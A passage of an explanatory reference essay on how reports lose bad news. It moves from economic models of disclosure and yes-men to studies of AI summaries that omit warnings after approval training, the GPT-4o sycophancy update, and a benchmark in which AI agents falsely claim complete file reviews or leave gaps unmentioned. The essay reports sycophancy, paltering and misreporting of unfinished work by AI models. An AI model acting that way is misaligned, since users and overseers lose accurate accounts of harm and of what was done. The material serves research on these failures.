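The assumption about cost matters least, as long as the cost is small. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, covers models in which disclosure has a fixed cost. Suppose that proving a score costs the officer 0.1 on the score's scale. An officer at the cut-off score $T$ gets $T-0.1$ by speaking and $T/2$, the average score of the silent districts, by staying silent. These are equal at $T=0.2$, so officers with lower scores stay silent. The ministry can't tell a district at 0.02 from one at 0.18, but it knows that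 both are badly off and can send grain to both. With a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody speaks and silence carries no information.

Silence does more damage when the reader is short of time. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts about a product, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a minister has time to read ten of forty district letters, and his secretary picks the ten most cheerful. If the worst-off of those ten districts is at 0.75, the minister can infer that the other thirty are no better and average about 0.38. He isn't misled about the country as a whole, but he can't tell which of the thirty districts is starving.

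### When the officer may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that their firms could release without commercial harm. One of his answers is that investors can't be sure a silent manager knows anything. A manager who has no news cannot prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and appear to have none.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates the same problem with Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who repeatedly told senators in 2007 that he could not recall events they asked about. Both a witness with something to hide and one with a bad memory would give that answer. Smith suggests clinical trials as a commercial example, because outsiders don't know when the results arrive.

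To see how much an officer can hide this way, suppose he learns his district's score with probability $p$ and otherwise knows nothing. He still can't lie. If he learns the score, he reports it when it is above $x$, the estimate the ministry would form from silence, and stays silent when it is below.

Silent officers are then of two sorts. A share $1-p$ of all officers know nothing, and their districts average 1/2. A share $px$ know that their score is below $x$, and their districts average $x/2$. The ministry's best estimate for a silent district is the weighted average of the two. At the cut-off, the officer is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so this estimate must equal $x$:

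$$x=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac12+px\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-p)+px}$$

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

$$\frac p2x^2+(1-p)x-\frac{1-p}{2}=0$$

The positive solution simplifies to

$$x=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

| Chance that the officer is informed | Cut-off, and the ministry's estimate of a silent district | Share of officers who are silent | Share of silent officers who are hiding bad news |
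|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When nine officers in ten are informed, the ministry knows that about two thirds of the silent ones are hiding bad news. Those officers' districts average only 0.12, but the remaining third have ordinary districts, which raise the ministry's estimate for silent officers' districts to 0.24.

Now suppose that the ministry sends grain wherever its estimate is below 0.2. Every district below 0.2 is silent, because its officer is either hiding the score or doesn't know it. The ministry estimates all of them at 0.24, so no district that needs grain gets any, even though no officer has lied and the ministry has reasoned correctly. If 95% of officers knew their district's score, the estimate would be 0.18 and every silent district would get grain.

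The ministry can't fix this by being more suspicious. Smith notes that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could justify. If officers hid more districts, the additional ones would be better than 0.24 and would raise the average. If they hid fewer, ignorant officers would make up more of the silent group, which would also raise the average.

The ministry could, however, decide in advance to treat every silent district as if it had a famine, whatever it believed. Informed officers would then speak up, and the ministry would send unnecessary grain to many of the districts whose officers were ignorant. That may be worthwhile if one officer in ten is ignorant and sending unneeded grain does much less harm than missing a famine. If half of the officers are ignorant, the ministry would have to treat half the country as starving.

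News from elsewhere can also expose an officer who has been hiding something. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to investors who learn of bad news independently. Suppose travellers tell the ministry that the harvest has failed and that no district can be above 0.5. With $p=0.9$, the ministry's estimate for a silent district falls from 0.24 to 0.12. An officer whose district is at 0.2 now wants to report it, because 0.2 is better than the new estimate. If he produces the figure immediately, the ministry can tell that he had been withholding it.

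Smith cites research which found that firms forecast bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, and suggests that managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. Both motives depend on someone later finding out what the manager knew, so they are weaker for an officer whose ministry rarely checks past reports.

### Claims that nobody can check

The officer who had 400 tonnes in store and reported 1,000 lied, which Grossman, Milgrom and Dye rule out in their models. If nobody will ever weigh the grain, he can report any figure without penalty. Economists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in 1982.

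Suppose an officer wants the ministry to think his district is 0.1 better off than it is. The ministry then can't rely on exact scores. If it believed them, he would add 0.1, and the ministry would learn to subtract it, so he would add more. Two vague words can still convey some information. If "bad" means a score below 0.3 and "fine" means anything above, the ministry reads them as 0.15 and 0.65. An officer at exactly 0.3 wants the ministry to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he is indifferent. An officer at 0.05 prefers "bad", because "fine" would exaggerate his district's condition by more than he wants.

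A mildly biased officer will therefore still admit to a disaster. As his bias grows, the range of scores he calls "bad" shrinks, and at a bias of 0.25 it disappears. The frightened officer is worse because he wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth is. He sends the same word every time, so the ministry learns nothing from it.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, point out that the sender's bias is self-defeating in Crawford and Sobel's model, because a reader who knows about the bias allows for it and is right on average. The bias also hurts the sender. They observe that a bank would then have its own reasons to separate its analysts from its investment bankers, since their conflict of interest makes the analysts less believable without making anyone overpay.

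But a ministry that correctly ignores its officers' letters still doesn't know where to send grain. It makes little difference to people in a starving district whether the minister believes the word "adequate" or has learned that it is meaningless. The objection at the start of this section shows at most that an informed reader won't be systematically misled, not that news of harm will reach him.

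### Readers who take reports literally

Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that financial analysts' recommendations are too optimistic and that some investors believe them anyway. Their model includes both credulous readers, who take messages at face value, and sophisticated readers, who know how senders behave and adjust for it. If there is no upper limit on the figures a sender can give, the model has an equilibrium in which every message is inflated. Sophisticated readers then subtract the inflation and recover the exact truth, while credulous readers believe the inflated figures.

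When the sender cares about the average response, how much he exaggerates depends on the share of readers who take him literally. Suppose an officer wants the ministry's departments to believe, on average, that he has 50 tonnes more than he does. If half of them take his figure literally, he must add 100 tonnes, because the other half will subtract whatever he adds. If only one in ten takes it literally, he must add 500. So the fewer departments believe his figure, the more he inflates it, and the more he misleads those that do.

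The sophisticated departments can subtract the right amount from a report only because they know the officer's bias and how many of their colleagues are credulous. Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier, knew neither when he discounted the 1958 harvest reports, and he discounted them far too little. Real forms may also have a highest rating, and Kartik and colleagues note that with such a limit, reports are fully revealing only up to a certain point. Above that point, inflated reports pile up at the top, and even an expert reader can't tell them apart.

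Silence also does more harm when the reader is credulous. In the earlier example, suppose the ministry doesn't think about incentives and assumes that silent districts are average. Informed officers can then safely hide everything below 0.5. With $p=0.9$, silent districts average about 0.30, but the ministry puts them at 0.5.

Kartik and colleagues would call this deception, which they define as using communication to induce false beliefs and exploiting them. Their definition excludes withholding information to exploit a belief that is imprecise but not false. By that standard, Dye's manager does not deceive investors who know the odds, although he may hide the same facts from them.

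### Paying people to agree

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains how an employer can get flattering reports without wanting them. In the model, as summarized in the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number. An employee can produce an estimate that is more accurate the harder he works, and the boss has a rougher one of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can judge his effort only by comparing his answer with hers. An honest and careful answer should usually be closer to hers than a careless one, so she pays him more the closer it is.

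This works until the employee gets some idea of what the boss thinks. Suppose an officer's scales read 400 tonnes, with a typical error of 100. The minister has her own guess, with a typical error of 200. The officer hears that her guess is about 900, though the rumour could easily be off by 100. Assume these errors are independent and follow bell curves, and that nobody knows anything else about the district.

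The minister's guess is evidence, so even an officer who cared only about the truth would give the rumour a weight of one sixth and report 483 tonnes. But an officer paid for matching her guess should report what he expects it to be. The rumour is much better evidence about her guess than his scales are, so he gives it a weight of five sixths and reports 817.

Knowing his incentives only partly helps the minister. She can use her own guess to estimate the scale reading from his report, but she doesn't know exactly what rumour he heard, and undoing the weighting multiplies the rumour's error by five. Her estimate is typically off by 500 tonnes, although the scales were accurate to about 100 tonnes. Most of the value of weighing the grain is lost, even though both people know exactly what the other is doing.

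If she paid the officer a flat salary instead, he would have no reason to distort his figure, but also no reason to weigh anything. According to Prendergast, firms may forgo incentive pay, accepting less effort to get more honesty. He also concludes that the pressure to conform tends to centralize decisions, which makes sense if the people at the bottom mostly repeat what those at the top already think.

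Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a firm need not choose between effort and truthful reporting, because an optimally designed contract can make the worker provide both. Judging work subjectively therefore doesn't have to produce yes-men. Their result is less reassuring for organizations whose promotions depend on a superior's general impression, because nobody there has designed the contract.

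An adviser can slant his advice even if he wants nearly the same things as the person he advises. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an agent recommends one of several projects to a principal, who can also reject them all. He shares her preferences, except that he doesn't count the value she would get from rejecting them all. Under some conditions, he recommends a project that looks better to her even when both would be better off with another. For example, an official might ask for a new road when grain would help more, because he expects the minister to doubt him and refuse if he asks for grain.

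### Losing the warning in stages

These models mostly have one sender and one reader, but real reports pass through several people. If five layers each pass on four warnings in five, like the offices described earlier, only about a third of the warnings get through ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). For nine in ten to get through, each layer would have to pass on about 98% of them.

A minister who knows these numbers can still learn a little from silence. Suppose a district has a shortage one year in five and there are no false alarms. With one layer between him and the district, silence lowers the chance of a shortage from 20% to about 5%. With five layers, the chance falls only to about 14%. He would be right to worry about every silent district, but he can't tell which of them are more likely to have a shortage.

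The figure of one third assumes that each layer decides independently whether to pass a warning on. If all five layers fear the same superior and either all speak or all stay silent, 80% of warnings arrive. The failures then cluster, probably in the years when that superior is most frightening.

Layers of reporting also make Dye's problem worse. Suppose village clerks know the true score nine times in ten, and each of the four offices between them and the district officer carelessly loses it one time in five, whether it is good or bad. The officer then knows the score only 37% of the time, and the cut-off below which he can safely stay silent rises from 0.24 to 0.44. Accidental losses below him therefore make it easier for him to hide bad scores deliberately.

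### Strategy without ill will

These results all hold without an adversary. A channel can stop carrying news of harm if the reader can't tell whether a silent mediator knew anything, can't check what mediators claim, or rewards them for agreeing with her. Credulous readers make the problem worse, but it can also occur without them.

The mediators don't want anyone to starve either, but most of them are strategic, because they choose what to say by working out what the reader will believe. If Dye's officer were told that the ministry had already weighed his grain, he would no longer gain anything from silence, which shows that his purpose was to keep the ministry's estimate up. When he knows about a shortage and stays quiet for that reason, he is deliberately concealing it, even though he does nothing to defeat a check and becomes more open when the ministry grows more suspicious.

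Prendergast's yes-man, by contrast, doesn't need the minister to believe him. If she saw the scales but still judged reports by how close they came to her old guess of 900, he would keep reporting a figure near 900. His case is therefore the best support in this literature for the claim that rewards alone can distort the information passed on, even when no one intends to mislead.

The models assume that mediators, including the yes-man, work out which report is best for them. They don't describe how someone might fall into the same pattern by habit. That could happen if a ministry kept promoting officers who happened to stay silent at the right times, until those who remained had learned what not to mention without asking why.

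## Do AI summaries leave out bad news, and does approval training cause it?

If summaries that leave out a warning score higher, approval training makes the omission more common, even though nothing in the procedure refers to what the reader will believe. A ministry that promotes officers who happened to stay silent works in much the same way.

### How a slight preference can remove a warning

Suppose the secretary's summarizer can produce only two summaries of the forty district letters. They are identical except that one includes a sentence warning that three districts are running out of grain. 60% of raters prefer the one without the warning, perhaps because it is shorter and reads more smoothly.

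Developers usually convert such choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If $r_o$ is the reward for omitting the warning and $r_w$ the reward for including it, then

$$P(\text{rater prefers omission})=\frac{e^{r_o}}{e^{r_o}+e^{r_w}}=0.6$$

This gives $e^{r_o-r_w}=0.6/0.4=1.5$, so omission earns a reward that is higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

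The developers then train the summarizer to earn high rewards, but penalize it for departing from its starting point, because a model that pursues reward without limit tends to produce strange text. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the summarizer omitted the warning 10% of the time before this training, and let $q$ be the share afterwards. Apart from a constant, training maximizes

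$$q\ln 1.5-\beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.9}\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\ln 1.5=\beta\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\right]\quad\text{and so}\quad\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac19\times1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, the odds of omission are 1.5 to 9, so $q$ is one seventh. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor of 1.5 becomes $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, so the odds are 57.7 to 9, or about 6.4 to 1.

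| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of summaries that omit the warning after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% |

With a weak penalty, the model therefore omits the warning almost every time, even if raters only slightly prefer the omission. Developers can get the same effect without changing the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model drafts $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. In this example, any draft without the warning gets a higher reward than those with it, so the system returns the warning only if every draft contains it. With 19 drafts, each 90% likely to include the warning, the chance of that is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. This chance is the same whether 60% or 51% of raters preferred the omission.

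The 60% and 10% figures are invented. The calculation also assumes that only two summaries are possible, that the reward matches the raters' average preference exactly, and that training reaches the best solution. None of these assumptions is quite true of a real system, whose rewards also depend on many other features of a summary. The values of $\beta$ are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

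The most important assumption is that raters prefer the omission. Suppose 90% of the raters who read the letters choose the version with the warning. Once more than a fifth of all raters read the letters, the majority favours the warning. If two fifths read them, the split is 60–40 in favour of the warning. Training amplifies whichever preference the majority holds, so with $\beta=0.1$ it now cuts the omission rate from 10% to about 0.2%.

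Researchers have some evidence that raters favor sycophantic answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes work by Mrinank Sharma and others, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. In existing data on human preferences, they also found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The paper also summarizes a formal result that training increases sycophancy if, among the answers the model would give without that training, those that endorse the user's belief tend to earn higher rewards. But a rater who likes being agreed with may still want to hear about a famine, so this evidence doesn't establish that raters prefer summaries without warnings.

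### Softer wording

An AI summary of district reports can weaken bad news by changing "people are starving" to "food supply remains a concern", or it can leave out the starving district entirely. A minister who reads the weakened version may respond too slowly, but if the district is missing, the summary gives him no sign that a response is needed. Most studies have measured changes in tone, which software can score without a list of what the summary should include.

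Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, classified texts and their AI summaries as positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across models, the summary's label differed from the original text's in 26.42% of cases. The models were mostly small and openly available, along with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, so the rate may not apply to current systems.

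The errors ran in both directions. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports them separately for news interviews and Amazon reviews. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 14.2% of interview summaries were more positive than the interview and 10.6% were more negative. For reviews, the figures were 7.9% and 8.1%. The most common change between a review and its summary was from positive to neutral, which is hard to explain if the models were simply biased towards good news.

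Alessa and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect what people buy, by showing 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The published abstract describes summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

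The researchers chose examples in which the framing changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, only 1.4% to 2.2% of review summaries made that particular change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reversing a review's framing can change a decision, but it doesn't show that the average summary makes people buy more.

Hotel summaries lean more clearly towards good news. In *Soft Deception by Design*, slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap reached about 0.45 for low-quality hotels, and it was larger where there were few reviews. The summaries therefore make good and poor hotels look more alike than the reviews do.

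Some of this gap may come from the measurement. The scoring tool, VADER, adds up the scores of emotional words and rescales the total to between -1 and +1, so a long text with many mildly positive words can score close to +1. Glowing reviews also leave little room for a summary to score higher, which would make the gap smaller for those hotels whatever the summarizer did. Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and user engagement causes the bias, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

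Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They used the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet to summarize 13,777 political news articles. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. It could neither confirm nor refute the rest, many of which added accurate background.

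The summaries were accurate but calmer than the articles:

| Quality of the article | Articles with it whose summaries had less or none | Articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Summaries can often leave out anger without losing information about harm. Fear is closer to a warning, and the browsers preserved it better. However, the software that labelled fear matched human labels only 74% of the time. The summaries also toned down praise. Of the articles favourable to Republicans, 41.2% received less favourable summaries, compared with 34.9% of those favourable to Democrats.

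The summarizers seem to move strong language, positive or negative, towards neutral, which fits the Amazon results better than a general preference for good news does. This would still harm a ministry that sends grain only where reports sound alarming, because it would lose the signal it acts on, while a less enthusiastic account of a good harvest would do it little harm. Xia and colleagues say their audit can't determine the cause, which could include the products' instructions and safety policies as well as the models' training.

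### Missing facts

The browser study's accuracy test checks whether the article supports each sentence in the summary. A summary could therefore score 100% and still omit the article's only warning. To detect omissions, researchers have to start from the article and check which of its points appear in the summary.

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI summaries of quarterly reports and earnings calls from large US companies. AI models compressed each document to roughly 4% of its length. Other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook was positive, negative or neutral. With summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model, the verdict changed for 31.5% of the quarterly reports, compared with 7.0% when the same model reread the original.

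The researchers split the documents into individual facts to see what the summaries left out. They labelled some facts as headlines, such as a main financial result, and others as context, such as a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting cost. Context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% in their summaries. Summaries of earnings calls left out less context, probably because the calls are shorter and the same number of bullet points could cover more of them.

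Lee and colleagues then took summaries that had changed the verdict and put the missing qualifications back. For quarterly reports, this restored the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts instead. Leaving out the qualifications had therefore caused some of the changed verdicts.

But some of the missing qualifications were favourable. Some models' summaries moved the verdict towards optimism and others towards pessimism. A summary can make a company's loss look worse by omitting that it came from a single lawsuit, or make its profit look better by omitting that a customer has left. In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's management warned that it could not guarantee an end to problems on older programmes. Two models' summaries treated this warning differently, and a reader with only one of them would have no way of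 knowing that.

Length alone could explain much of the loss. When a summary must cut 96% of a document, a caveat that makes sense only beside its headline is easy to drop, even if no rater has ever objected to one. The models could also keep more caveats when asked. When the researchers told GPT-5.4-mini to preserve caveats and comparisons at the same length, changed verdicts fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. Giving it more space helped less. Even with 40 bullet points, verdicts changed much more often than they did on rereading.

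A summary of many documents can leave out bad news because the documents containing it were never selected. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, studied Weibo, a Chinese social media platform that summarizes discussions of popular hashtags. Its system picks some posts and summarizes only those. Across 2,421 hashtags, Liu and Zhang collected an average of 266 posts per hashtag, of which the system had picked about nine.

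The selected posts were more positive than the full set, and the summaries were more positive still. If a summarizer chose nine cheerful letters for a minister, even a perfect summary of them would mislead the minister, and comparing it with those letters would not reveal the problem.

Weibo may have its own commercial or political reasons to favour positive posts, so this bias can't be attributed to approval training. Timing could also matter. The full set included posts from up to three days after a hashtag last appeared on the popular list, and the system may have chosen its sample before some of them were written. Liu and Zhang found no significant effect of the summaries on the tone of later posts, but at the time users had to open a folded summary to read it, and many may not have.

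A system can also leave out bad news simply because few people reported it. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries of opinions can amplify the majority's view and weaken the minority's. This might explain part of the hotel results, since most guests were satisfied. But it probably doesn't explain all of them, because the gap was largest for hotels with mediocre or poor ratings, where the majority should have been less positive. In the minister's case, three of the forty districts report a shortage, so if a summarizer accurately conveyed the typical letter, he would read that stocks were adequate.

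### Before and after approval training

Most of these studies tested finished products. To learn whether approval training caused the distortion, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training.

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) compares models' summaries of Reddit posts and news articles before and after preference training. The researchers took two openly available models that had learned by imitating example summaries and trained versions of each with two methods: PPO, which uses a reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the model directly from raters' choices. The sentiment of the summaries varied 30–40% less after PPO and 25–30% less after DPO. Three annotators who examined 50 pairs also found the PPO summaries less expressive.

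Their finding fits the flatter tone of the browser summaries, but the effect of $\beta$ is puzzling. A higher $\beta$ penalizes a model more for departing from its starting point, so it should preserve more of the original emotional range. Krasitskii and colleagues report the opposite. The variance was 0.210 before PPO, 0.184 after PPO with $\beta=0.05$, and only 0.073 with $\beta=0.2$. They attribute most of the suppression to the penalty, which shouldn't by itself make an expressive model less expressive. The study would need replication before it could count as strong evidence, and it measured tone, not whether the model kept warnings.

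Approval training can also add facts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human ratings with training on another AI model's ratings, includes summaries of a Reddit post. The imitation-trained model wrote that the poster bought a gaming computer without telling their mother, who is angry and wants it returned. The model trained on human preferences added the prices and the mother's rule against spending more than 2,000 kroner without permission, but left out that the poster hadn't told her, arguably the least flattering part of the story.

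One example can't show how often either thing happens. But a rater can read a Reddit post in a minute and notice that a summary lacks detail. By the earlier calculation, training should help in that situation. Raters are less likely to notice missing detail when they would have to read forty letters or a quarterly report.

The clearest before-and-after evidence about bad news comes from answers to shoppers, not summaries. Liang and colleagues tested a model in a simulated marketplace. When the model had information that a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, its answers disclosed this in 61.9% of cases before RLHF and 25.8% afterwards.

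Liang and colleagues also report that RLHF made paltering more frequent and more harmful. One of their examples is a description of an investment fund that mentions its strong past returns but leaves out its high risks, much like a summary that omits a warning. Paltering is harder to measure than false claims because people often disagree about whether a text is misleading in this way. When the researchers asked human participants to label several kinds of misleading text, agreement among the participants was only slightly better than chance.

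### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

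OpenAI's tests had not caught this. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly wrong, and their warning reached the people who could have delayed the update. But OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy that could have backed up the warning, and it gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

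The update changed several things at once, so it was not a controlled test of user ratings. OpenAI said only that the ratings had probably contributed. The episode also involved conversations, where the user's opinion is usually clear, and OpenAI did not measure whether the model's summaries left out more bad news.

According to OpenAI, the updated model could also validate users' doubts and encourage their anger. Pleasing a reader can mean confirming their fears, so a minister who already suspects a famine might receive a summary that exaggerates it.

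### Changing what the reader asks for

If a summarizer responds to its reader's wishes, its reports should change when those wishes change. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model tables of statistical results and asked for a neutral account, an honest account, brutal criticism, or the strongest case that the findings were important. They never asked for a false statement. Each table showed a real effect, no effect, a study too small to tell, or an apparent change that failed a check for a confounding factor. They collected 30 reports for each combination of request and result, 480 in total, and had another model judge them.

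Requests for criticism had the expected effect: when the table showed a real effect, 29 of the 30 critical reports wrongly cast doubt on it, compared with none of the neutral ones. Requests for good news did not generally lead to false claims of a positive result. All 30 reports on the small study were wrong, but most of them stated too confidently that there was no effect. Across all 480 reports, the judge found only five that made the results look better than they were.

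The confounding factor is the closest thing in this experiment to a warning, and the model handled it well. The judge found no factual errors in the 120 reports on the tables that included it, even when the prompt asked for the most favourable case. This is evidence that models don't always drop warnings when a reader hopes for good news.

However, this warning was easy to pass on because the table was short and marked the result as failing the check in all four groups of tasks. A summary could much more easily leave out a shortage mentioned once, in the twenty-third of forty letters. The judge's labels were also inconsistent. For the real effect under critical prompts, it labeled 97% of reports as reaching a wrong conclusion and 100% as changing only in tone, although the definitions it was given ruled out applying both labels to the same report.

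The prompts also told the model what to look for, so a one-sided report could result from following instructions. Balani and Panda describe another study, by Asher and others, in which two AI agents refused a direct request to produce significant results but searched for them when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. Neither study compared models before and after approval training.

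None of these studies isolates the effect of approval training on whether summaries omit harm. Researchers could test this by planting a warning and an equally prominent piece of good news in several hundred long documents, then counting how often each appears in the same model's summaries before and after training. If approval training only makes summaries shorter or flatter, they should omit both at similar rates. Researchers could also train one version on ratings from people who had read the documents and another on ratings from people who hadn't. If the calculation about raters is right, the second version should omit more of the warnings. The comparison is simpler when an AI agent reports on its own work, because the transcript already records what it did.

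## Why do AI agents report unfinished work as finished?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running programs or searching the web, and then tells the user how it went. Unlike the summarizer in the earlier examples, which reported on other people's grain, an agent reports on its own work, like an officer who manages a granary and also sends its figures to the ministry.

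The user usually reads only the agent's final report, but the software also keeps a full transcript of the agent's actions and its tools' output, which researchers can compare with the report. If an agent reports that it read all 240 files and the transcript shows that it opened 90, the report is false, whatever the agent intended.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test based on this comparison. It gives agents five review jobs, with one to four defects hidden in each set of files.

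| Job | Files | Example of a hidden defect |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | The service stores full payment-card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing payments software | 221 | An access check covers only the first account in a batch |
| Sign-off on mathematical proofs | 240 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
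| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Nobody sabotaged the agents' tools or gave the agents a reason to lie. Each of the eight proprietary models could fit any one of the five sets of files entirely in its context window. Each agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review.

The eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, ran in their own companies' coding tools. Four openly available models ran in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

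Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI judge then sorted these incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user.

| What the agent told the user | Incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything | 409 |
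| Nothing about the gap | 213 |
| It had not covered everything | 152 |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, and more than half for every model. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

The prompts had asked how the agent scoped its review, so leaving a gap unmentioned resembles leaving the "shortages" box empty on a monthly return, though it may seem milder than denying the gap. Counting only false statements would also have given a distorted picture of some models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 denied the gap in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted it in the rest.

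### A test that ignores intent

Smyth and colleagues can show that an agent overclaimed by showing that it reported an action that does not appear in the transcript. They don't need to show what the agent believed, as one would to show that a person lied. The quality of the work doesn't matter either. An agent that reads half the files but reports a full review overclaims even if it finds every defect. If it reads every file, it can report a full review without overclaiming, even if it finds nothing.

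The comparison also nearly establishes that the agent meets the knowledge test from the start of this reference, which is whether the mediator holds information that contradicts its report. The record of which files the agent opened is in the text it is working from. The comparison does not show whether the agent meets the purpose test, because an agent that wanted the user to be fooled would produce the same mismatch as one that writes "I reviewed all the files" because reviews usually begin that way.

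Somebody still has to decide whether a phrase such as "a thorough review of the repository" claims that every file was read. Smyth and colleagues left this judgment to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the agent's report and the list of touched files but not the transcript.

The criterion also misses some false claims. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked it to sign off. In some runs, the model certified the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It had opened the file in these runs, so the transcript alone would not have shown that the claim was false. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking it. If so, it was much like the incurious officer, who believes figures he has never examined.

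### What the user loses

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed hidden defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

| Run | Hidden defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a full review | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

The false claim did not itself cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects than those that falsely claimed a complete review, partly because many admissions came from the proof job, whose defects were hard to find. But a user who believes a review is complete may release the software instead of finishing the review or asking someone else to.

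Delegating work to subagents improved coverage. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to delegate parts of the job to subagents (copies or other models working under it) or forbade this. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

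Of the reviews that were still incomplete, however, 93.8% were misleading, up from 80.7%. There were fewer misleading reviews overall (183 instead of 276), but a user who received an incomplete review was less likely to be told it was incomplete. Perhaps the main agent often had no evidence of the missing work. It may receive only what its subagents send back, and Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The combined record would then contradict the report even though the main agent's own information didn't.

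These rates apply only to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also cite a study by Ningzhi Tang and others of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. The problem therefore occurs in ordinary use, but this figure does not measure how often, because it is a share of the episodes and not of the sessions.

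### When the task cannot be done

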